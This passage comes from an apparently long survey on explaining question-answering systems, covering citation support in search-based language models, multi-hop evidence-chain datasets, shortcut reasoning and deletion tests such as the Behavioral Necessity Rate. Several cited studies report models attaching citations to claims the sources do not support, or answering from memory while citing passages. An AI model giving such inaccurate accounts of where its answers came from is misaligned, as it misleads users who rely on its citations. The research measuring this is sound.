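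Deletion also produces text unlike anything the model trained on. In the bridge example, sentence 2 alone leaves "It" with nothing to refer to. A fall in probability might then reflect the odd input rather than the missing evidence. Deletion can also raise the probability. On MultiRC, the model was more confident when given only the words that LIME ranked highest than when given the full paragraph, with a sufficiency score of −0.079. Retraining the model on texts with deletions would make such input familiar, but the test would then apply to a different model. Changing a fact, for example replacing 1932 with 1935 throughout, keeps the text natural, and researchers now use this approach to test citations.

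### How often a cited passage supports the sentence

Language models that search the web usually select evidence and answer together, linking each sentence they write to a source. Recent studies of grounding have found that the source often doesn't support the sentence.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on research questions from a pool of 130. A program extracted each statement with its link and fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the statement. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the statements, so a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the statement.

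As the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models released since then may do better.

The method probably understates the models' performance somewhat. It treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, although the citation may have covered only the last one. It also counted a statement as a failure if the judge was uncertain.

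Other studies show how much the design matters. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, one of the two benchmarks from which Onweller and colleagues took their questions. On that benchmark, citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of search engines and research agents, found citation accuracy of 40 to 80 percent.

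*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. An automatic classifier found support for 47.1 percent of the 12,175 cited statements it could score. The classifier was stricter than human coders, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated 56.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 45.3 to 68.6. Almost 5,000 other factual statements had no citation.

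Some of the more alarming figures count whole answers rather than individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50 to 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, only about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. A long answer can easily contain at least one unsupported statement. If each of ten statements had an independent 90 percent chance of being supported, only about 35 percent of such answers would be fully supported.

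A model hasn't necessarily invented a claim just because the cited page doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims were supported by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Such claims need a better citation, but the answer itself doesn't have to change.

### Whether the model used the passage it cites

Some systems write the answer first and then search for a source to cite. Wallat and colleagues observe that such citations cannot reflect how the model produced the answer, however well the source supports it. When a model writes the citation along with the answer, only an experiment can show whether the model used the cited passage.

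The experiments described earlier, which copied words from an answer into another passage to see whether the model would then cite that passage, are suggestive but hard to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the passage, citing it could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. Their control also showed that a high citation rate can be misleading. When they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, it cited those passages 79 to 90 percent of the time, but it cited them every time without the planted words.

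Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the passages or from its memory, instead of testing the citation. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that gives the false number is using the passages, and one that repeats the original is using its memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the answers that could be classified came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same rate as for answers from the passages.

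The rates depend on how believable the false date is. A model with 7 billion parameters answered from memory 4.6 percent of the time when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3 percent when it moved by more than a century. An early version of the test left the original date in the passages' titles, where the model could still read it, which roughly doubled the measured rates. Larger models may notice that the date is wrong. In about a quarter of cases, the model with 14 billion parameters gave the false date but objected that the source seemed wrong.

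Abbas and colleagues also ran an automatic entailment checker on the answers and cited passages, and it did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary use, where memory and source usually agree and checking for support can't show which one the answer came from. It doesn't fit their own test, in which the cited passage contained the wrong date. A good checker should have detected the conflict between the passage and the answer, so the result also shows that the checker was weak.

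*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests that citing can run in parallel with answering. Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to cite. That tendency depended heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same entity, here Uganda. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most influential. Amplifying the components involved in citing by 20 percent restored over 90 percent of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions about single facts.

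Anyone who can rerun a system can try the substitution test on a single answer. The new value should be plausible, and it must replace the old one everywhere, including in titles. If the answer keeps the old value, its citation does not show where it came from. If the answer changes, the passage determined it in the second run. In the original run, though, the passage and the model's memory may have agreed, so either could have produced the answer. Of 220 answers that the 7-billion-parameter model could give without any passages, 191 followed the altered passages, so a model that can answer from memory does not necessarily do so.

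## Linking facts into an evidence chain

A quoted sentence can explain the answer to a lookup question because it contains the answer and clearly matches the question. The sentences behind a multi-hop answer may look unrelated until the reader works out how they fit together. One question in HotpotQA is about a member of the Seattle rock group Mother Love Bone who died just before the release of its album *Apple*, and asks for his former band. The answer is Malfunkshun. The dataset marks five supporting sentences, shortened here:

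1. *Return to Olympus* is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun.
2. It came out after the band had broken up and its lead singer, Andrew Wood (later of Mother Love Bone), had died.
3. Mother Love Bone was a rock band from Seattle.
4. Its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped to make it successful.
5. Wood died days before the planned release of its first album, *Apple*.

An evidence chain spells out the links between the sentences needed to answer a question. Here, the reasoning begins at sentence 5, which identifies the musician as Wood. Sentence 4 gives his full name, sentence 2 places him in an earlier band, and sentence 1 names that band. Sentence 3 adds almost nothing. Someone reading from the top would instead start with an album that the question doesn't mention.

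### How much of the chain each dataset records

For most HotpotQA questions, Yang and colleagues gave workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, the first of which linked to the second. The workers wrote a question that needed both paragraphs and marked the sentences that determined the answer. In a sample of 100 questions, 42 percent required finding something in one paragraph and looking it up in the other, as with Wood. Another 27 percent compared two things, and 15 percent asked for something that met several conditions, such as a former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra". The annotation has the same form for all three types, a set of marked sentences.

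R4C adds the links for 4,588 of these questions, each with derivations by three different workers. In its format, a derivation for the Malfunkshun question might be:

- Andrew Wood / died just before the release of / *Apple*
- Andrew Wood / was a member of / Mother Love Bone
- Andrew Wood / was the lead singer of / Malfunkshun

Inoue and colleagues told workers not to skip links that seemed obvious. For a question about when Barack Obama's wife was born, the derivation had to include his marriage to Michelle Obama as well as her date of birth. Other workers checked the derivations in the development set and judged that 95 percent were enough to answer the question without the articles.

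R4C is too small to train a system from scratch. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, therefore generated 192,606 questions automatically. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, combines Wikipedia text with Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. Its evidence is two triples:

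- (7th Earl of Exeter, father, 6th Earl of Exeter)
- (6th Earl of Exeter, father, 5th Earl of Exeter)

*ConRAG* (2026) notes that this type of question gives no hint of the intermediate entity, which here is the father. The two triples identify him, but they don't state the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather. Ho and colleagues used 28 such rules to generate questions. Most adults know this rule, but a model that produces both triples has not shown that it can apply it.

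Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built 24,814 questions by joining simpler ones, so they knew the links from the start. They joined two questions only if the answer to the first was a name that appeared in the second. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" comes with three sub-questions:

1. Where did Billy Giles die? (Belfast)
2. Which part of the UK is #1 in? (Northern Ireland)
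3. What is the currency of #2? (pound sterling)

The placeholders #1 and #2 stand for earlier answers, so they show which step depends on which. A step can also depend on two separate earlier steps. For example, another question asks when the chain that gave McDonaldization its name first opened in the country where Horndean is. The sub-questions that identify McDonald's and England can be answered in either order, but the last sub-question needs both answers. MuSiQue has six such patterns of dependency, with two to four hops.

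Of the four datasets, MuSiQue marks links most explicitly, but it locates the supporting text less precisely than HotpotQA. It identifies supporting passages rather than sentences (*Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, 2023).

### When the linking facts are general knowledge

The wording of most of these questions makes the steps fairly clear. To find the nationality of James Miller's wife, one would naturally identify the wife first. Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, contrast this with "Does a suit of armor conduct electricity?" That question doesn't mention materials, so one has to think of asking what armor is made of. Science questions, whose linking facts are general knowledge, are often like this.

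*QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2019) is a set of multiple-choice science questions that each require two facts from a corpus of about 17 million sentences. For example, the answer to one question about what can cause a forest fire is static electricity, and a valid chain is that static electricity can cause sparks and sparks can start a forest fire. Sparks link the two facts but appear in neither the question nor the answer, like friction in the example of the two sticks.

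QASC gives only one gold chain per question, although there may be several good ones, and it has no examples of bad chains. Jhamtani and Clark's eQASC adds both alternative good chains and bad ones. They generated up to ten candidate chains for each question and asked three workers whether each chain was a reasonable argument for the answer. Only about 26 percent of the 98,780 chains were judged valid. The workers agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.37), and chains without a majority counted as invalid, so some of the rejected ones are probably acceptable.

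*Best of Both Worlds* (2022) concludes that explaining the answers to QASC's questions is harder than giving them. Systems had reached 90 percent accuracy on the questions, but only 76 percent of the questions had any valid chain in eQASC. The conclusion may well be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. Every question in QASC already has a gold chain from the same corpus, so for the other 24 percent, the search that proposed the candidate chains failed to find a valid one.

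According to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021), WorldTree's explanations average about six facts, and those in its second version range from one to 16. The dataset labels the central and connecting facts described earlier. In the two-sticks example, "friction raises an object's temperature" is a *central* fact. "A stick is a kind of object" is a *grounding* fact, which links a general term to something in the question, and "to rub together means to move against" is *lexical glue*, which links two wordings.

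*Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (2021) counts 3,705 uses of central facts, 2,131 of grounding facts and 1,612 of lexical glue in the training and development sets of the original version. About half of these uses therefore serve to connect the other facts. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) treats lexical glue as not strictly necessary for the inference.

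In the explanation graphs of Jansen and colleagues, facts are linked only by shared words. Two facts about friction, for example, are linked because both contain "friction". The graph doesn't record what follows from the two facts together, whereas an entailment tree includes these intermediate conclusions.

### Semantic drift

Shared words are a poor guide to whether two facts belong together. In *semantic drift*, each link looks sound but the chain as a whole goes astray. Jhamtani and Clark give two chains for the answer that sponges eat krill and plankton:

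- Valid: Filter feeders eat krill and plankton. Sponges are filter feeders.
- Invalid: Whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals. Sponges contain microscopic animals.

Nothing in the second chain concerns what sponges eat. It links whales to sponges only through "tiny animals" and "microscopic animals", but it is easy to accept because its facts are plausible and its conclusion is correct. One way to detect the flaw is to replace sponges with something else that fits the second fact. Ponds also contain microscopic animals, but it doesn't follow that ponds eat krill. In the valid chain, the conclusion would still follow if sponges were replaced with any other filter feeder.

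Thayaparan and colleagues report that drift increases with the number of hops, probably because the number of possible paths multiplies at each step. If every fact shares a word with 20 others, a search that starts from one fact can follow 20 paths of one step, 400 of two steps and 8,000 of three. Very few of the long paths will be good explanations, even though every step in them connects two facts that share a word.

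### Splitting the question into steps

An operational explanation, which gives the steps to an answer, can consist of sub-questions, as in MuSiQue, or of simple operations. Break, a dataset that Wolfson and colleagues released in 2020, splits questions into operations of this kind. One HotpotQA question asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. In steps, the explanation would be:

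1. Count the members of LostAlone.
2. Count the members of Guster.
3. Check whether #1 equals #2.

HotpotQA's answer is yes, because the supporting text names three members of LostAlone and three founding members of Guster. Writing out step 2 exposes a possible mistake, since a band may have more members than founders. Someone who sees only the two sentences could easily miss this.

Sometimes the steps are hard to find because the question doesn't mention them. StrategyQA, which Geva and colleagues released in 2021, consists of yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The question mentions no dates, but a sensible approach is to find out when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then compare the dates. The annotators wrote out such steps and supplied Wikipedia paragraphs as evidence.

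### Building a chain

The evidence is hard to find mainly because a later passage may have little in common with the question. *HOP, UNION, GENERATE* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about Copsi, whom William the Conqueror made earl of Northumbria. The question is which two rivers meet at the town where he then went to live. The article on Copsi mentions York, and the article on York names the rivers Ouse and Foss. But a system that evaluates each article separately may instead select one about a publisher called Two Rivers Press.

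*Iterative retrieval* deals with this by using what the system has already found to guide the next search. Jhamtani and Clark generated their candidate chains in this way, with a method from QASC:

1. Search for the question and answer together, and keep the top 20 facts.
2. For each of these, find four more facts. Each must share a word with the first fact that is not in the question or answer, and a word with the question or answer that is not in the first fact.
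3. Discard any pair that has no word from the question or no word from the answer.
4. Keep the ten pairs with the highest combined search scores.

In the forest-fire example, the first search could find the fact that static electricity causes sparks. The second fact must then contain "sparks" and a new word from the question, such as "forest". The method needs the answer in advance, so it finds an argument for that answer and does not show how a model reached it.

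In *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), a language model directs the search. It splits a MuSiQue question into sub-questions, finds evidence for one hop at a time and uses each answer in the next hop. A language model also checks every hop. If the system has to replan, it keeps the hops that passed and rewrites only the rest. It also rejects a final answer that is only an intermediate one, such as Belfast in the question about Billy Giles's currency. A wrong hop may still pass the check, and every later hop then builds on it.

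Other methods choose all the facts at once. They treat the facts as points in a graph, connect related ones, and look for the group with the best total score. Most are older systems, from the period that Thayaparan and colleagues survey. TableILP (2016) used linear programming, a standard way to find the best combination under fixed constraints. ROCC (2019) favored sets of facts that were relevant, covered the question, and overlapped little. Neither needed gold explanations for training. However, someone has to design the scoring rules, and a rule that favors shared words can cause drift.

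A model can instead learn to score chains from examples. Jhamtani and Clark trained a version of BERT on eQASC's valid and invalid chains. Its top-ranked chain was valid for 55 percent of test questions, compared with 47 percent for ranking by search scores alone. The highest possible result was 76 percent, because the other questions had no valid candidate. They also trained a version on chains with the repeated nouns replaced by letters, so that the valid sponge chain became "X eat Y" and "Z are X", therefore "Z eat Y". This version reached 54 percent, which suggests that a chain's form contains much of the information needed to score it.

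Zhao and colleagues' system, HUG, learns to select evidence from questions and answers alone. It selects a set of documents and then a set of sentences within each, and a language model writes the answer from those sentences. Because nobody has marked the right sentences, training considers many likely selections and increases this sum:

probability of the correct answer ≈ sum over selections of p(documents) × p(sentences, given the documents) × p(answer, given the sentences)

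A selection contributes more if the correct answer is easy to produce from it, so the system learns to prefer such selections. The system also judges the documents as a set, which matters when one document leads to another. On HotpotQA questions of this type, the sentences it selected had an F1 of 71.0 against the gold sentences, compared with 55.2 for a version that judged documents separately. The answer scores were much closer, at 75.7 and 71.6, so the simpler version must often have answered correctly from the wrong evidence.

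A system trained with gold evidence still did much better than HUG, with an evidence F1 of 87.4 compared with 72.5 on HotpotQA, and 75.2 compared with 44.4 on MuSiQue. HUG also outputs a set of sentences without links between them, even though connections between documents influence which sentences it selects.

These figures are useful for comparing methods, but they are a poor guide to what is possible now, because all of these models had fewer than a billion parameters. Recent work does not always score the evidence either. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a language model on MuSiQue's sub-questions but tests it only on the final answer.

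### HotpotQA's joint score

Yang and colleagues wanted a single score that would be low if either the answer or the evidence was poor. They measure precision and recall for the words of the answer and for the selected sentences, then combine them for each question:

- joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision
- joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall
- joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall)

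Suppose a system correctly answers "Malfunkshun" and selects only four of the five marked sentences, with no others. Its answer precision and recall are both 1. Its evidence precision is also 1, but its evidence recall is 0.8. Joint precision is therefore 1, joint recall is 0.8, and joint F1 is 1.6 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.89.

The table compares this selection with others, assuming the same correct answer for each. The last row includes a sentence invented for this example and treated as if it came from another article: "Andrew Wood sang in Malfunkshun before he joined Mother Love Bone."

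| Selected sentences | Joint precision | Joint recall | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All except 3 (Mother Love Bone was from Seattle) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| All except 1 (the only one that names Malfunkshun) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 3, 4, 5 and the invented sentence | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

A selection that leaves out sentence 3 gets the same score as one that leaves out sentence 1, although the first omission does no harm and the second removes the answer from the evidence. The last selection is arguably the best explanation in the table, because one sentence directly states the link between the two bands. It gets the lowest score because that sentence is not in the gold set.

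The order of the five sentences and the links between them don't affect the score, so a system that misunderstood how they fit together would still get full marks if it selected all five and gave the right answer.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, also object that HotpotQA's score gives no credit for evidence that shows exactly why a model reached a wrong answer, even though such evidence could help a user notice the mistake. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain the model, but the score measures agreement with a correct explanation.

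They proposed also checking whether the answer appears in the selected sentences. If a system gives A answers, with I inside its selected sentences and O outside them, its score is I ÷ (A + O). They also built a model that could answer only from the sentences it selected. Its joint F1 was slightly lower than that of the model they started from (50.7 against 52.5), but it did better on the new check (70.6 against 60.5). In a study with 40 participants, people were also better at judging whether its answers were correct. The study compared only three models, so it can't establish which score best predicts usefulness, but it shows that a higher joint F1 doesn't always mean a more helpful explanation.

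Some datasets partly correct this problem. Ho and colleagues also multiply the precision and recall of the triples into the score, so a system loses marks for wrong links. R4C allows for alternatives by comparing a derivation with the closest of its three references. When Inoue and colleagues scored derivations by qualified workers this way, the average F1 was 69.0 with one reference and 75.6 with all three. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from wording, because the score compares spelling and treats "is in" and "is located in" as different relations.

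People don't get full marks on HotpotQA. When Yang and colleagues compared the original annotators' answers and evidence with those of new annotators, the joint F1 was 82.6, and the answer and evidence both matched exactly for only 52 percent of questions. Their 2018 model scored 41.4 when given ten paragraphs and 17.9 when it had to search Wikipedia. Gaps that large clearly reflect real failures. But a system that scores in the 80s may have missed a necessary sentence or chosen different evidence from the annotator, and the only way to tell is to read its evidence chains.

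## Testing whether the answer depends on every link

A system can give a correct answer and a correct evidence chain without having used the chain. Take MuSiQue's question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, whose chain leads from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. A model could also reach the answer in other ways:

- It may recall the answer, or one of the facts, from its training.
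- It may find a shorter path that the annotators didn't mark, such as a passage saying that Giles died in the UK.
- It may rely on a surface cue. If only one passage mentions a currency, the model can name that currency without learning anything about Giles.

A model that takes one of these routes may still give the right answer when part of the chain is missing. Researchers can therefore test for this by removing the evidence for one link and checking whether the answer changes. DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness score uses the same idea but removes all the selected evidence at once.

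### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

Researchers began to doubt multi-hop datasets soon after HotpotQA appeared. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each of a question's ten paragraphs separately and answered from the most promising one. It could not combine two paragraphs, yet it scored 67 F1, while the best systems at the time scored about 70.

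One of their examples is a question about the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Congo was established to protect. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can answer the question without using the paragraph about the reserve.

People can also answer many multi-hop questions without seeing every link. On 200 questions in which one paragraph leads to the other, students who saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87. Other students, who saw the paragraph with the answer but not the one leading to it, scored 82. Min and colleagues examined 100 such questions and judged that only 27 required both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the irrelevant paragraphs were poor decoys, and 26 contained more clues than necessary.

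In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence separately. It found a sentence containing the answer for 57 percent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5 percent for a random choice. One question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A model can find the sentence that places the Oberoi Group's head office in Delhi without linking the family to the group, because that sentence shares so many words with the question.

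These experiments show that a model *can* skip a hop, but not how often a given model does. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) proposed a test for what they call disconnected reasoning. If a question has two supporting facts, the model answers it twice, once without each fact. If the answer it is more confident in is right, the model did not need to connect the facts.

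Their example question is, in effect, which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. The intended route is to find the year, 1947, and then a country that became independent that year. A model can instead pick India because only the passage about India says when a country became independent.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 72 on HotpotQA, but only about 18 of those points came from connecting facts. HotpotQA's much simpler original model got roughly as many points that way, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement came from using shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can be unfair, because a model that had already learned when the Cold War began could connect the facts properly and still appear to have used a shortcut.

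### Removing one link at a time

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, applied a more direct test to three recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The researchers, from Tencent and Peking University, had each model answer every question under three conditions:

1. with the full text
2. without the evidence for one hop, repeated for each hop
3. without a similar amount of background text

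Removing background text serves as a control. If it did as much harm as removing evidence, the cause would be deletion in general.

Their measure is the *Behavioral Necessity Rate* (BNR). It uses only the questions that a model answers correctly with the full text:

BNR = average over these questions of (removals that make the answer wrong ÷ number of hops)

Here is an invented example with three such questions:

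| Question | Without hop 1 | Without hop 2 | Without hop 3 | Without hop 4 | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (two hops) | wrong | wrong | – | – | 2/2 |
| B (three hops) | right | right | wrong | – | 1/3 |
| C (four hops) | right | wrong | right | right | 1/4 |

The BNR is (1 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 3, or about 53 percent. Pooling all nine removals would give 4/9, or 44 percent, because questions with more hops would count for more. A question the model got wrong with the full text would not count, since the test measures whether a correct answer changes.

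The next table gives the averages for the three models, in percent, on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy with full text | Accuracy without background text | Accuracy without one hop | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |

Losing background text made almost no difference. Losing a hop did some harm, but most correct answers survived it.

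On HotpotQA, models that needed only the evidence containing the answer would have a BNR of 50 percent, because removing that evidence would make them wrong and removing the other hop would not. The actual BNR was 16.6 percent. With two removals per question, at least two-thirds of the correct answers must have survived both, so skipping the first hop can't be the whole explanation. The models may have learned the facts in training. The facts may also have appeared elsewhere in the text, because on this dataset Tao and colleagues removed only the marked sentences and left the rest of each article in place. And on a yes/no question, a model with no evidence can still be right by chance.

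The rates for the other two datasets are surprising given how their creators designed and tested them. Trivedi and colleagues selected MuSiQue's questions to require connected reasoning, yet its rate is only 27.4 percent. Ho and colleagues found that a single-hop version of BERT scored 8.7 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA, and concluded that many of their questions required several hops. But 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA have almost the same BNR. Testing with a small model from 2018 can reveal some shortcuts, but not how much a far larger model has memorized.

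### Rebuilding the questions

One response is to add text that misleads models that take shortcuts, as *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) did for HotpotQA. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, went further by adding complete false reasoning chains. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and Adam Dawes remade it. The added paragraphs describe another 1983 game, by Atari, and credit its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered correctly without these paragraphs but answered "Fields" when they were included.

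False chains of this kind lowered F1 by up to 45 percent in relative terms. But making a test harder doesn't necessarily make the remaining correct answers depend on every hop. When Tao and colleagues audited 300 of these questions, the average BNR was only 48.9 percent, though this was higher than on the standard datasets.

They therefore rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions more thoroughly. In their example, the question is about the museum that displays a manuscript by Evan Hale's son.

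1. They replace the names in the question, the evidence and the answer with invented ones, so that the model can't recall the answer. Evan Hale was originally Alan Reed, for example.
2. They split some links into two statements that are useless separately. One might say that the manuscript, *Winter Letters*, is entry E7 in a catalogue, and the other that entry E7 is on display at Harbor Museum.
3. They add complete competing paths. Hale's nephew also wrote a manuscript, which is on display at West Museum. A model can no longer just name the only museum in the text, and has to notice that the question is about the son.
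4. They insert all these facts into the original passages, check the result, and run the removal tests only after fixing the set of questions.

Two people checked 100 of the rebuilt questions, with a third settling disagreements, and they accepted 98.

The average BNR rose from 27.4 to 94.4 percent. The questions also became harder, with accuracy on the full text falling from 86–89 percent to 69–84 percent, so the two averages are based on somewhat different sets of correct answers. But the increase was just as large (67 to 70 points) among questions that a model got right in both versions. Removing background text still did little harm. When the models were wrong on the full text, about two-thirds of their answers were the endpoint of a competing path, which suggests that they had followed a chain, but the wrong one.

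A smaller experiment on 73 questions separates the effects of these changes. The average BNR was 23 percent for the original questions, 58 percent after the researchers renamed the entities and rewrote the evidence, and 91 percent after they added the competing paths. Reduced recall may not account for all of the first increase, because the surrounding passages still describe the original people and places, so renaming also stops them from providing an unmarked path to the answer.

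*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about what renaming shows. The researchers wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions, then replaced the names, dates and numbers with fictitious ones. All nine models tested lost 6.5 to 8.1 points of accuracy on reasoning questions whose answers changed. But when a model failed on a fictitious version, it gave the original answer only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that familiarity helps models in subtler ways than supplying a stored answer.

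That may be right, but the low figure doesn't rule out recall in the original versions, because a text about an invented space program contains few cues for recalling facts about Apollo. In the three models for which Tighidet and colleagues plot the results in detail, accuracy was lower when about half of the entities were replaced than when all were. This suggests that memory interferes when familiar names remain.

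### When one link is hard to find

A gentler test moves evidence instead of removing it. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 documents, two of them relevant, and varied the positions of those two. Ministral-8B, a small open model, answered 29.7 percent of MuSiQue's two-hop questions correctly when both were among the first six documents, and 18.7 percent when both were among the middle six. With one in each group, accuracy was 21.5 percent, closer to the lower score than the higher one. Zhang and colleagues call this the *weakest link effect*, in which accuracy falls to about the level of the least visible piece of evidence. The distance between the two documents mattered much less.

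Much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence rather than combining it. When both relevant documents were among the last six, telling the models which ones to use raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points. The researchers note that this is an upper estimate, because the models also no longer had to search the other 16 documents.

They also tested Qwen3-8B with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They report that with reasoning, it did as well among 18 documents as with the two relevant ones alone, and instructions pointing to the wrong documents did little harm. This seems slightly too strong for MuSiQue, where they report in the appendix that irrelevant documents did lower its accuracy and that naming the right ones still helped by about 3 to 5 points. Reasoning probably reduces the effect without eliminating it. It also required about six times as many output tokens on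 their other dataset.

The weakest link effect can be consistent with the low BNR on MuSiQue because BNR depends on the model and the instructions as well as on the questions. A model that can bypass a link shouldn't suffer when that link is hard to see, but the main models that Zhang and colleagues tested got less than 2 percent of MuSiQue questions right without any documents. These models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their instructions let them declare a question unanswerable. Tao and colleagues asked only for the answer, which encourages a model to fall back on memory or a guess.

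### What a low rate means

When the BNR is low, the evidence chain about Giles, Belfast and Northern Ireland still justifies "the pound sterling" to a reader, but it may not describe how the model reached that answer.

One objection is that removing a fact tests the dataset as much as the model. If the text repeats the missing fact, as the Calder Bridge passage did, even a careful reader will still answer correctly. Tao and colleagues accept that whether the remaining text supports the answer is a separate question from whether the model still gives it. Their results largely support the objection. The same models had a far higher BNR on the rebuilt questions, so the low rates on the original questions don't show that the models are unable to follow a chain.

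The objection is a good reason not to call the models careless, but it doesn't make the chain a faithful explanation. If a model would have given the same answer without the passage about Belfast, its answer isn't evidence that it used the passage, whether the cause is the model or the dataset.

A harder problem is that a model may follow every step but take one of the facts from memory, as most British adults would with the currency of Northern Ireland. Removing the passage about the pound would then not change the answer, even though the chain would describe the reasoning correctly and be wrong only about the source of one fact. BNR treats this case the same as a guess based on the only currency in the text.

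A high BNR also doesn't prove that the model reasoned as the chain describes. Tao and colleagues note that BNR measures whether a correct answer survives a deletion, not whether the model used the hop internally. Testing for internal use requires evidence from inside the model. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes internal "shortcut neurons" that link the first entity directly to the last.

The substitution test for citations can also check whether a single answer depends on a link. If every mention of where Giles died were changed to Dublin, and one of the passages gave Ireland's currency as the euro, a model that follows the chain should answer "the euro" instead of "the pound sterling".

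## Writing a free-text rationale

Evidence sentences and chains are little help with commonsense questions, which depend on knowledge that people rarely write down. For example, one question is what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape. The answer is "full of air", and one annotator explained it with "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." The question comes with no passage to quote, so the explanation has to be a free-text rationale.

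### How people wrote the main datasets

For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues gave each worker a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label. The worker then did two things:

1. Highlight the words essential to the label.
2. Write an explanation using at least half of those words and some others.

The other words mattered because a reason has to connect the key words, not just list them. Workers had to highlight words in both sentences for a contradiction, but for a neutral pair they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, which contains the unsupported detail.

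Automatic checks blocked copies of either sentence and explanations of fewer than three words. The researchers then searched for explanations that nearly matched an empty template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". These made up 11 percent of the total, and workers replaced them. Even so, the overall error rate in the sample the researchers graded was about 10 percent. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three.

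*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used a similar procedure to collect the commonsense explanations in CoS-E. Workers highlighted words in the question and then wrote an explanation of at least four words. The explanations were much worse. For *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, one of the researchers read all 1,221 explanations in the development set and judged that 88 percent added no background knowledge. For a question about why someone would like a large house, the whole explanation is "This word is most relevant". Wiegreffe and Marasović report that 529 questions have the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys", probably all from one worker.

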